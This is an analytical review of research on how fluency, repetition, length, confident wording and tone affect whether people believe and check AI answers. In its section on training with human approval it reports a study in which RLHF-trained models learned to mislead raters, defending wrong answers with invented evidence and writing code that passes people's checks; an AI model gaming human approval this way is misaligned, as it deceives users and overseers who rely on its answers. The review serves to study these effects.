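Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons to expect true statements to be easier to process than false ones. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should hear the correct height of the Great Pyramid more often than any particular wrong height. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent information more easily. Both reasons are plausible, although they concede that there is little direct evidence about how often easy statements in everyday life are true. Both reasons also depend on how people produce and pass on statements, so they may not apply to AI-generated text.

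If people learn the cue from experience, different experience should change it. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach gave people statements whose truth they could easily judge, such as that a day has 24 hours. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. When this group then judged statements they were unsure about, they called the hard-to-read ones true more often. They also began to treat repetition as a sign of falsehood. However, Vogel and colleagues report a later experiment that varied print and repetition together, in which people applied what they had learned only to the print and still took repetition as a sign of truth. A user who has learned from experience to distrust one kind of smooth text may therefore still trust other kinds.

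### When ease loses its influence

The illusory truth effect almost disappears if people judge whether each statement is true when they first see it. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.47 when people had only read the statements the first time, 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.10 when they had judged whether the statements were true. The confidence interval for the last figure includes zero.

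*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 527 people read statements about products from invented brands, some labelled as advertising and others as scientific studies. They later rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and the advertising label made no significant difference. In the second, people judged whether each statement was true when they first read it, and later rated repeated and new statements as equally true.

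Thinking about accuracy removed an irrelevant influence on these people's ratings, but they could not learn from it which products worked, because the brands did not exist. Primary studies that Ye and colleagues cite also suggest that the protection wears off after about two days.

A general warning reduces the effect much less. The effect was 0.34 in studies that warned people before first exposure that some statements might be false and 0.44 in studies that did not, but the difference was not significant after Ye and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies. When people instead got signs that particular statements were false, they later rated those statements as slightly less true than new ones, with an average effect of −0.18. Corrections given after people had read all the statements seemed especially effective, though only seven results support this. A chatbot's standing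 notice that it can make mistakes is more like a general warning than a correction.

People can also discount ease if they realise where it came from. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of judging a city's size by whether its name is familiar. Most people recognise Chernobyl but don't conclude that it is large, because they know it is famous for a nuclear accident. Henderson and colleagues point out that the same reasoning should weaken the illusory truth effect when the repetition is obvious.

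Their own results suggest that people often fail to do this. They tested people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and the effect was largest in the immediate test and shrank as the delay grew. If discounting were common, the effect should have been small in the immediate test, when repetition should be most obvious. However, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, found exceptions. In eight data sets from 1,105 people, the great majority rated repeated statements as truer, but a minority consistently rated them as less true.

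### Whether harder text makes people think

If ease encourages belief, making text harder to read might lead people to think more carefully about it. In 2008, Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. More people noticed the mistake when the question appeared in a hard-to-read font.

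The same study also included a question with nothing wrong in it, and fewer people answered it correctly when the font was hard to read. In both cases, the hard font made people less willing to go with the first answer that came to mind, which helped when that answer was wrong and hurt when it was right. The experiment therefore gives no clear sign that difficult print made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

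Adam Alter and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2007, reporting that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the font was hard to read. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers have had difficulty repeating this result. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that hard fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved.

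*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* criticizes how both Alter's group and a group that failed to replicate its result measured reasoning. Both used the share of correct answers, which does not separate how well people distinguish valid from invalid arguments and how readily they accept arguments in general.

The evidence leaves only the weaker claim that difficulty can slow people down and may sometimes make them hesitate over their first answer. Even the Moses result calls for some caution, because it relied on the same kind of manipulation that later failed with reasoning problems. Designers therefore have little reason to make AI answers hard to read, since doing so would make reading harder for everyone, including people reading correct answers, without reliably improving accuracy.

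### How far the experiments resemble an AI answer

Some of the laboratory manipulations are much closer than others to what happens when someone reads a well-written answer.

| What researchers changed | Effect on perceived truth | Resemblance to a well-written AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the print | Small in 1999; absent in Aktepe and Heck's experiments | Low, because text on most screens is already legible |
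| Rhyme, with the same meaning | Rhyming aphorisms seemed truer | Moderate, because only the wording changes, but AI answers rarely rhyme |
| Repetition in the same words | Modest and well established | Low when the user reads a claim for the first time |
| Repetition in different words | Present, and no smaller than with the same words | High when a chatbot restates something the user has already heard |

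The last row gives the best reason to apply this research to AI. A user who has already heard a common myth may find it slightly more believable when a chatbot repeats it in new words, because it is familiar. The same may happen when a chatbot states a wrong conclusion at the start of an answer and again at the end. But repetition within a single text can backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim up to seven times, and some readers took the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, so they believed the claim less.

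No row in the table covers what people usually mean by good writing, such as clear organisation, smooth transitions and well-chosen words over several paragraphs. The rhyme experiment comes closest, but it used single-sentence aphorisms. AI answers also usually give reasons, so a reader may believe an answer because of those reasons and not because it is easy to read. Longer answers tend to give more reasons, which makes the effect of fluency harder to isolate.

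The participants also couldn't look anything up, whereas chatbot users often can, and the researchers had mostly chosen statements that few people would know to be true or false. The experiments measured how true statements seemed, not whether people checked them, so they are more direct evidence that ease increases belief than that it reduces scrutiny. A user may find an answer slightly more convincing because it reads well but still open the source, particularly if the decision matters.

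Almost all the experiments also showed each participant a mix of easy and hard statements, or of repeated and new ones, so participants could feel the difference. Someone who uses one chatbot reads answers that are nearly all easy to read, so ease may do little to make one answer seem truer than another, although it could still make the chatbot seem more believable than a clumsier source. Experiments that show one group only repeated statements and another group only new ones would be more relevant to such a user. Ye and colleagues found only five results of this kind, with an average effect of 0.17 and a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to show whether there is an effect.

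## Whether fluency still signals accuracy when a machine writes

The third premise is that the fluency and richness of AI output are only weakly related to its correctness. Reber and Unkelbach's reasons for expecting true statements to be easier to process may not apply to machine-written text, so a link between fluency and accuracy in such text needs separate evidence.

### Why good prose used to be evidence

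In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers could learn about workers' ability from a signal that did not itself make anyone more able. Such a signal works if it costs able people less than it costs others. Suppose a well-written job application brings a worker $30 in extra expected earnings, and writing one takes $10 worth of effort from an able worker and $50 worth from a less able one. Only able workers will write them, so employers can tell who is able. If software then cuts the cost to $1 for everyone, all the workers will send well-written applications, and employers will no longer be able to tell from them who is able. A high cost alone does not make a signal work, because if a good application cost everyone $20, everyone would still send one.

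*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI writing. Polished prose used to take education and editing, so it was a sign, though an imperfect one, of a competent writer. A language model can write a polished false paragraph as easily as a polished true one.

Fluency signals accuracy only if it is more common in correct texts than in incorrect ones. Suppose half the texts on some subject are correct. If 80% of the correct texts and 20% of the incorrect ones are fluent, a fluent text has an 80% chance of being correct. If the figures are 95% and 90%, the chance is about 51%. A reader who learned to trust fluent texts in the first situation, and still trusts them as much in the second, will be about 29 percentage points too confident.

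Clumsy writing would still be a warning in the second situation, because only a third of clumsy texts would be correct. But just 7.5% of the texts would be clumsy, compared with half in the first.

These percentages are invented. Fluency may also still help distinguish between systems, since early language models wrote worse and made more mistakes, but that doesn't help someone judge separate answers from one current chatbot.

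Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers could tell true summaries from false ones when fluency could not help them. They wrote false summaries, including one that credited silk to an invented Hua Dynasty, and matched them to true ones in length and tone. In a study of 81 people, those who saw only the text rated the false summaries 6.28 out of 10 for truth and the true one 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The true summary in this condition was about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk and matcha, so the topics may have affected the ratings. The experiment suggests that readers could not tell true from false, but it cannot show that good prose misled them because it included no clumsily written summaries for comparison.

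### What happened to job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people apply for one-off coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the text responded to the particular job, and the rest on qualities such as relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone.

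Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for how well it was tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers spent about a minute and a half on the average application, but those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. In applications from March 2024 onwards, the same improvement in score helped only as much as bidding $14.85 less. Proposals no longer predicted how well the job went, even though their scores varied more than before. Those written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT.

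Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation is more extreme than what happened on the platform, where proposals still had some influence.

The study supports the theory of costly signalling better than it supports a claim about fluency. Even before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailoring but not significantly more for general qualities, which included clear English. A worker could polish one proposal and paste it into every application, so polish was weak evidence of the effort behind any one of them.

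Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed about five million cover letters from the months around the launch of the same platform's AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. Employers also began to give more weight to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion, but they followed the market for only five months.

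These employers adapted quickly once tailored text became easy to produce, so people can learn to give a signal less weight. However, the employers could compare many applications side by side, and they found out whether the work was good. Chatbot users often get no feedback. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments relied on a consistently wrong assistant about as much as on a consistently right one.

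### Whether writing quality still predicts good research

The evidence from research papers is less clear, partly because academic readers have tended to reward prose that is hard to read. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, so the more complex texts were, if anything, less fluent. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among recent papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

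Changes over time in what reviewers reward are hard to interpret, because either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, tried to separate the two by comparing 124,615 human reviews of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 with machine reviews of the same papers. One family of language models wrote the machine reviews from a single prompt in early 2025. The models applied the same standard to every year's papers, so any change in what they rewarded should come from the papers.

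In 2018, an abstract with one standard deviation more long, non-technical words got a human rating 0.142 standard deviations higher, other features being equal. By 2025 the human figure had fallen to −0.015, while the machine's had barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. The 2018 human figure comes from only 922 papers, and the trend across all the years is more gradual, with humans' weight on such words falling by about 0.01 a year relative to the machine's. Human reviewers still responded to some aspects of style, rewarding variety in sentence length.

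Other results from the same conference conflict with these. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that easier writing was a slight advantage up to 2023 and somewhat difficult writing was an advantage afterwards. When Zheng repeated the analysis on abstracts, the earlier correlation reversed and the later one disappeared.

AI-written research isn't always easy to read. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a journal they help to edit. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and the average score on a standard reading-ease formula fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Heavily AI-generated submissions accounted for nearly all of both changes, and the editors rejected almost all of these submissions. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) likewise reports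 that papers with strong signs of AI use scored 25% to 50% lower on reading ease and about 30% higher on promotional language. Reading-ease formulas count syllables and words but ignore how well the sentences in a paragraph connect, so the text may read more smoothly than its score suggests.

AI help is not a reliable sign of weak work. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared 69,209 papers in health informatics and found that AI-assisted ones did no worse in early citations. These were published papers, whereas the editors of *Organization Science* saw all submissions. The AI-assisted papers more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries. Their English may previously have made some of these researchers seem less competent than they were, in which case good prose was a misleading signal even when it was hard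 to produce.

None of these studies measures whether the research was accurate. Publication, review scores and citations all depend on people who have read the prose. A weaker correlation may therefore mean that good writing has become poorer evidence of accuracy, or only that reviewers have begun to dislike writing that sounds like AI.

### How training on approval can widen the gap

A chatbot's own answers raise a further problem, because developers train chatbots partly on human approval. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

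1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

If r is the score of an answer, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

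Raters cannot check everything, so their choices partly reflect how long and how assured an answer is, and the reward model learns to score answers partly on those qualities. Suppose it gives 2 points for being correct and 1 for being polished. Raters would then prefer a plain correct answer to a polished wrong one 73% of the time under the formula, which is fairly sensible. But when the chatbot cannot produce the correct answer, only polish can raise its score, so training rewards it for polishing its mistakes. As more of the wrong answers become fluent, the reader moves from the 80% case towards the 51% case.

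Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that are now long out of date. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After RLHF, people approved more answers on both tasks, but the models did not get more answers right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

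On the reading task, the trained model got better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tried. A model trained on approval can therefore exploit anything raters fail to check, and its output need not become more fluent. The raters were also short of time. Developers now train models on many tasks where a program can verify the answer, and on those tasks a wrong answer gets no reward for being polished.

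Training a raw language model to be an assistant clearly changes its writing style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the same human-written openings to raw models and their assistant versions, and kept continuations of similar length. One detector of AI text flagged 9.2% of the raw models' continuations and 98.5% of the assistants'. But the detector does not measure whether people find the text easier to read or more convincing, and the comparison covers all of the later training, not just training on approval.

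### Style in automated ratings and public rankings

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and these automated judges respond to style as well. The machine reviewer in Zheng's study still rewarded elaborate words in 2025, when human reviewers no longer did. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that six open-weight models rated the readability of abstracts from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, between 1987 and 2024. Their ratings rose sharply after 2022, although standard formulas showed the abstracts getting harder to read. The paper attributes this to AI judges favouring the smooth style that AI writing assistants produce. If so, training a chatbot on such ratings would push it further towards that style, whether or not its answers were correct.

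Public rankings based on votes have a similar weakness. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers to their request and vote for one. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, in *Does style matter?* (2024), added style to the formula that turns votes into rankings:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (difference in style).

LMArena ranks models by users' votes. When the ranking was corrected for the length and formatting of answers, length mattered most, and some small models fell while some larger ones rose. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation came second on LMArena, while the public version ranked around thirtieth. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and a voter can reasonably prefer a clear layout. But a high rank shows that people liked a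 model's answers, and they may not have checked whether those answers were right.

### The case for deferring to a fluent answer

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that trust in fluent answers is misplaced. AI systems have become far more accurate, and if nearly all of a chatbot's answers are right, a user who believes them will nearly always be right, even if the prose is no evidence at all. Checking also costs time. If p is the share of answers that are correct, s the chance that a check reveals an error, L the loss from accepting an error and k the cost of checking, then a check is worth making when

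(1 − p) × s × L > k.

Suppose a check takes $2 worth of time and finds half of all errors, and an error costs $100. The check is worth doing at 90% accuracy, where it saves $5 on average, but not at 99%, where it saves 50 cents. If an error would cost $10,000, the check is worth doing even at 99%.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They acknowledge that this is not always irrational and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person. In all three of their experiments, the GPT-4o assistant was wrong about half the time. The second gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. The third paid some people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right.

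| Experiment | Correct without AI | Followed AI when it was right | Followed AI when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

The d′ values are rough calculations from the two rates before them. Most groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong. People given pay and feedback did much better but still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

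People had some reason to follow the assistant, because most groups got fewer than half the problems right without it. In the third experiment, people without pay or feedback averaged 49.6% with the assistant, compared with 42.4% on the one problem they had to solve alone. The assistant gave no overall benefit to those with pay and feedback, who averaged 63.3% with it and 64.2% alone.

People's confidence is harder to justify. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant. But the assistant made these errors because of hidden instructions, and a current model would solve the puzzles almost every time. Someone defending deference can therefore argue that it matters less that people handle wrong answers badly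 as those answers become rarer.

### Why high average accuracy does not reveal the errors

Greater accuracy reduces the number of errors that users accept, but it does not show them which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones are fluent. About 950 answers are then fluent, including nine of the ten errors. A user who accepted only the fluent answers would be right 99.05% of the time, compared with 99% for a user who accepted every answer.

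Rare errors can also be harder to catch, even for a perfectly rational reader. Imagine someone who knows how accurate the AI is, wants to be right as often as possible, and has a d′ of 1. A doubtful-looking answer from a very accurate system is still probably right, so the best acceptance threshold falls as accuracy rises. In signal detection theory, it is c = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′, which gives these results:

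| AI accuracy | Share of wrong answers the reader rejects | Wrong answers accepted per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 15 |
| 80% | 19% | 16 |
| 95% | Under 1% | 5 |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 50% to 80%, the reader accepts about as many wrong answers as before, because the AI makes fewer errors but the reader's lower threshold for accepting answers lets more of them through. At 95%, the reader catches almost no errors and accepts far fewer wrong answers only because the AI makes fewer.

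That may be a good policy for someone who wants to save time on everyday questions, but it is a poor one for a person whose job is to catch the AI's errors, because a reader who follows it would let through nearly everything. If a mistake could injure a patient, the reviewer should set a higher threshold for accepting an answer, even if that means rechecking many correct ones.

Most users know less than this imaginary reader, because they have no figure for the AI's accuracy on their kind of question. A chatbot could be right 99% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on local tax rules, if those made up 2% of its questions and it was right on 99.8% of the rest. If it writes equally well about everything, a user who moves from a recipe to a tax return can't tell from the prose that the risk of error has risen.

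## Length, confident wording and finished appearance

A chatbot can give the same answer in nine words or a hundred, confidently or doubtfully, and as a chat message or a formatted report. The answer is equally correct in every version. If only the presentation changes and readers believe one version more or check it less, the presentation must be the cause. Researchers find it hard to change only the presentation, because a model that has to write more or sound doubtful often changes its argument too.

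### The gap between a model's confidence and a reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, compared how confident language models were in their answers with how confident people were after reading them. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini, which answered trivia questions. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers did three things:

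1. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, and took the highest as the model's confidence.
2. They asked the model to explain the option it had chosen.
3. They showed a participant the question and the explanation, without the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

Trivia questions have no answer options, so the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

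They then compared both kinds of confidence with the facts. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |average confidence − share correct|,

where n is the number of answers in a band and N is the total. For discrimination they used a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

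| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUC 0.75), but readers did little better than chance (AUC 0.59). Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these AUCs correspond to d′ values of about 1 and 0.3.

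Part of the readers' calibration error comes from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a spread of confidence levels, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the original trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions that participants saw. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain the gap in discrimination, because the readers and the model rated the same answers.

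The explanations evidently did not convey the information in the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that training on human preferences rewards long and convincing explanations. The other is that a model writes its explanation after its answer, one word at a time, and the words most likely to follow an answer are ones that support it, even if the model gave that answer a low probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier experiments whose results are consistent with this account. The models rarely hedged, and in one set of tasks they stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

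### Longer explanations and less certain wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations by telling the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, at three different lengths. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third version, at about nine words, gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

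Readers were much less confident when the wording was less certain. They were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in those with short explanations than in those with none. The evidence for a difference between long and short explanations was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times more likely if there was a real difference than if there was none.

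The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Extra length therefore acted like a lower threshold for accepting any answer, right or wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and used their length as a cue. But careful reading might not have helped much, because these readers knew too little to judge the reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Extra reasons did not make up for their lack of knowledge. People who thought they knew a topic well were not significantly better than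 others at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment did not isolate length completely, because the models wrote a new explanation for each version. Readers of a long explanation saw more reasons as well as more words. Changing the wording also changed the content, sometimes badly. In one example about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation for option A ended by stating that the correct answer was D. A reader who lost confidence in option A may have been reacting to that contradiction rather than to the words "not sure".

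The researchers had also assigned the three wordings without regard to the model's confidence, so a doubtful tone was no guide to whether an answer was right. To estimate the effect of linking the two, they reanalysed only the ratings where the wording matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the probability was 65% or lower, and "sure" explanations when it was above 75%. Among the matched ratings, readers' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for PaLM 2, and calibration error was lower for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result, but other cut-offs also tended to improve on the original explanations.

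Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants noticed doubtful answers more often, but they didn't know the right answers. Such wording is therefore likely to be most useful to people who can look things up, which these participants could not.

### Whether signs of doubt lead people to check

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs that users were checking answers in real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Other things being equal, the ratio of requests for evidence to replies that moved on was 10% higher after answers with uncertain wording, and the ratio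 of disputes to replies that moved on was 4% higher. These differences are small, and the wording may not have caused them, since models probably hedge more on questions that people would check anyway. The records also don't show whether users opened another website.

One experiment found that a detailed display of uncertainty can make people check an AI's answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of three displays: a single uncertainty score, a red highlight on each uncertain word, or a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

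People who saw the diagram clicked about 32 links per 100 answers, compared with 56 in the group without a display, and also searched the web less. One of them explained that the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Yet they agreed with the AI no more often than the group without a display, and were less confident in their own answers. By contrast, people who saw the highlighted words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% without a display, but did not check significantly less. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 62% to 66%.

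The diagram changed the layout, the amount of information and the level of detail, so the experiment cannot show which of these reduced checking. It does show that people may treat a richer account of an answer's weaknesses as a substitute for checking elsewhere. That could be a sensible way to save time if the scores were reliable, but the researchers note that models' scores are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong.

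### Whether a medium length is best

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found that the shortest wrong answers were not the easiest to catch, as they would be if longer explanations simply made people more trusting. They asked 24 professionals to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. Each answer consisted of a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. The researchers made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion and leaving the analysis as it was. They divided the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three equal groups by length.

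| Length | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Correct answers accepted (95% interval) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) | 0.3 |

The d′ values are rough calculations from the two rates. If they are accurate, people discriminated best when answers were of medium length and could not discriminate at all when answers were short.

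The result is too uncertain to support a rule about the best length. The intervals are wide, and those for medium and long wrong answers overlap considerably. More importantly, each question had only one answer, at whatever length GPT-5 produced, rather than three versions of different lengths assigned at random. Each length group therefore contained only two or three wrong answers on average. If the medium group happened to contain a couple of obvious mistakes, it would look better for reasons unrelated to length. The statistical model allowed for differences in question difficulty, but with so few questions it could not reliably separate their effect from that of length.

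The errors were also unusual because a reader could catch them just by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the analysis, and some participants did notice "a switch at the end". When a model makes an ordinary mistake, its analysis usually supports the wrong conclusion. More text then gives the reader more reasons to believe the mistake, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, and may not contain any contradiction. The two studies don't really conflict, because Friedman and colleagues tested whether people notice an inconsistency, while Steyvers and colleagues mostly tested whether people could judge claims about subjects they didn't know.

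### A warm tone and the decision to verify

Tone is easier than length to change without changing the content. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a GPT-4.1 chatbot's answer to each, three of which were wrong. For about half the participants, the chatbot had rewritten the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

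Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but the estimate is imprecise. For visits to ordinary websites, it is compatible with anything from cutting the odds to a tenth to tripling them. Personal habit mattered far more than the question or the tone. 82 people visited an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. The researchers describe this trust as an existing attitude, but they measured it after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected it.

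People agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because the increase for correct answers was not quite significant (p = 0.057). But the two estimates are almost the same size, each roughly a doubling of the odds that a given participant would agree. Warmth may therefore have made people more willing to accept any answer, and there is no good evidence that it worked specifically on wrong ones. Even this interpretation is tentative, because the effect was smaller and not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. Warmth also did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong one.

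Checking did not reliably help either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably because the researchers had picked wrong answers that were common in search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which many websites call the world's deadliest animal. A participant who checked that answer could find apparent confirmation and become more confident in a mistake. The participants may have been unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

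### Work that looks finished

People may also judge an answer by how finished it looks, and even by how fast it appears on the screen. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people who imagined writing with an AI tool rated its text most highly when it appeared at a medium speed of about 600 words a minute. The experiment did not measure whether people checked the text.

The headings and tidy layout that make a document look finished can also help people find mistakes in it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales staff data analyses by Llama 3.1 70B and asked them to list the flaws. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only one price. Five of ten people noticed this when the analysis was in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine noticed it when the researchers laid it out in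 clear steps. The samples were tiny, the two groups took part in separate surveys, and clear steps made little difference to whether people noticed most other flaws.

The closest thing to a randomised test of finished-looking text is *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), in which Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid researchers to edit scientific abstracts for an imaginary conference. When participants were not told who had written the abstracts, they changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI-written ones more readable. When participants knew the source, they edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts; their edits to the AI-written ones increased little, if at all.

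The trial shows that people leave readable text alone more often, but it does not show that they miss more errors in it. It measured editing rather than fact-checking, and the AI and human abstracts differed in ways other than polish. The lighter editing may also have been justified, since reviewers were no less likely to accept the abstracts that had started as AI text.

Anthropic has much more data on finished-looking work, but did not run an experiment. Its AI Fluency Index covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. "Fluency" here means skill in working with AI, not ease of reading. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what the company calls artifacts, such as code, documents or interactive tools. Anthropic (2026) used another Claude model to record which of 11 user behaviours appeared in each conversation.

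| User behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

People who used artifacts gave more direction but did less visible checking. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain this, because they were also more likely to refine the work, and in the whole sample, people who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

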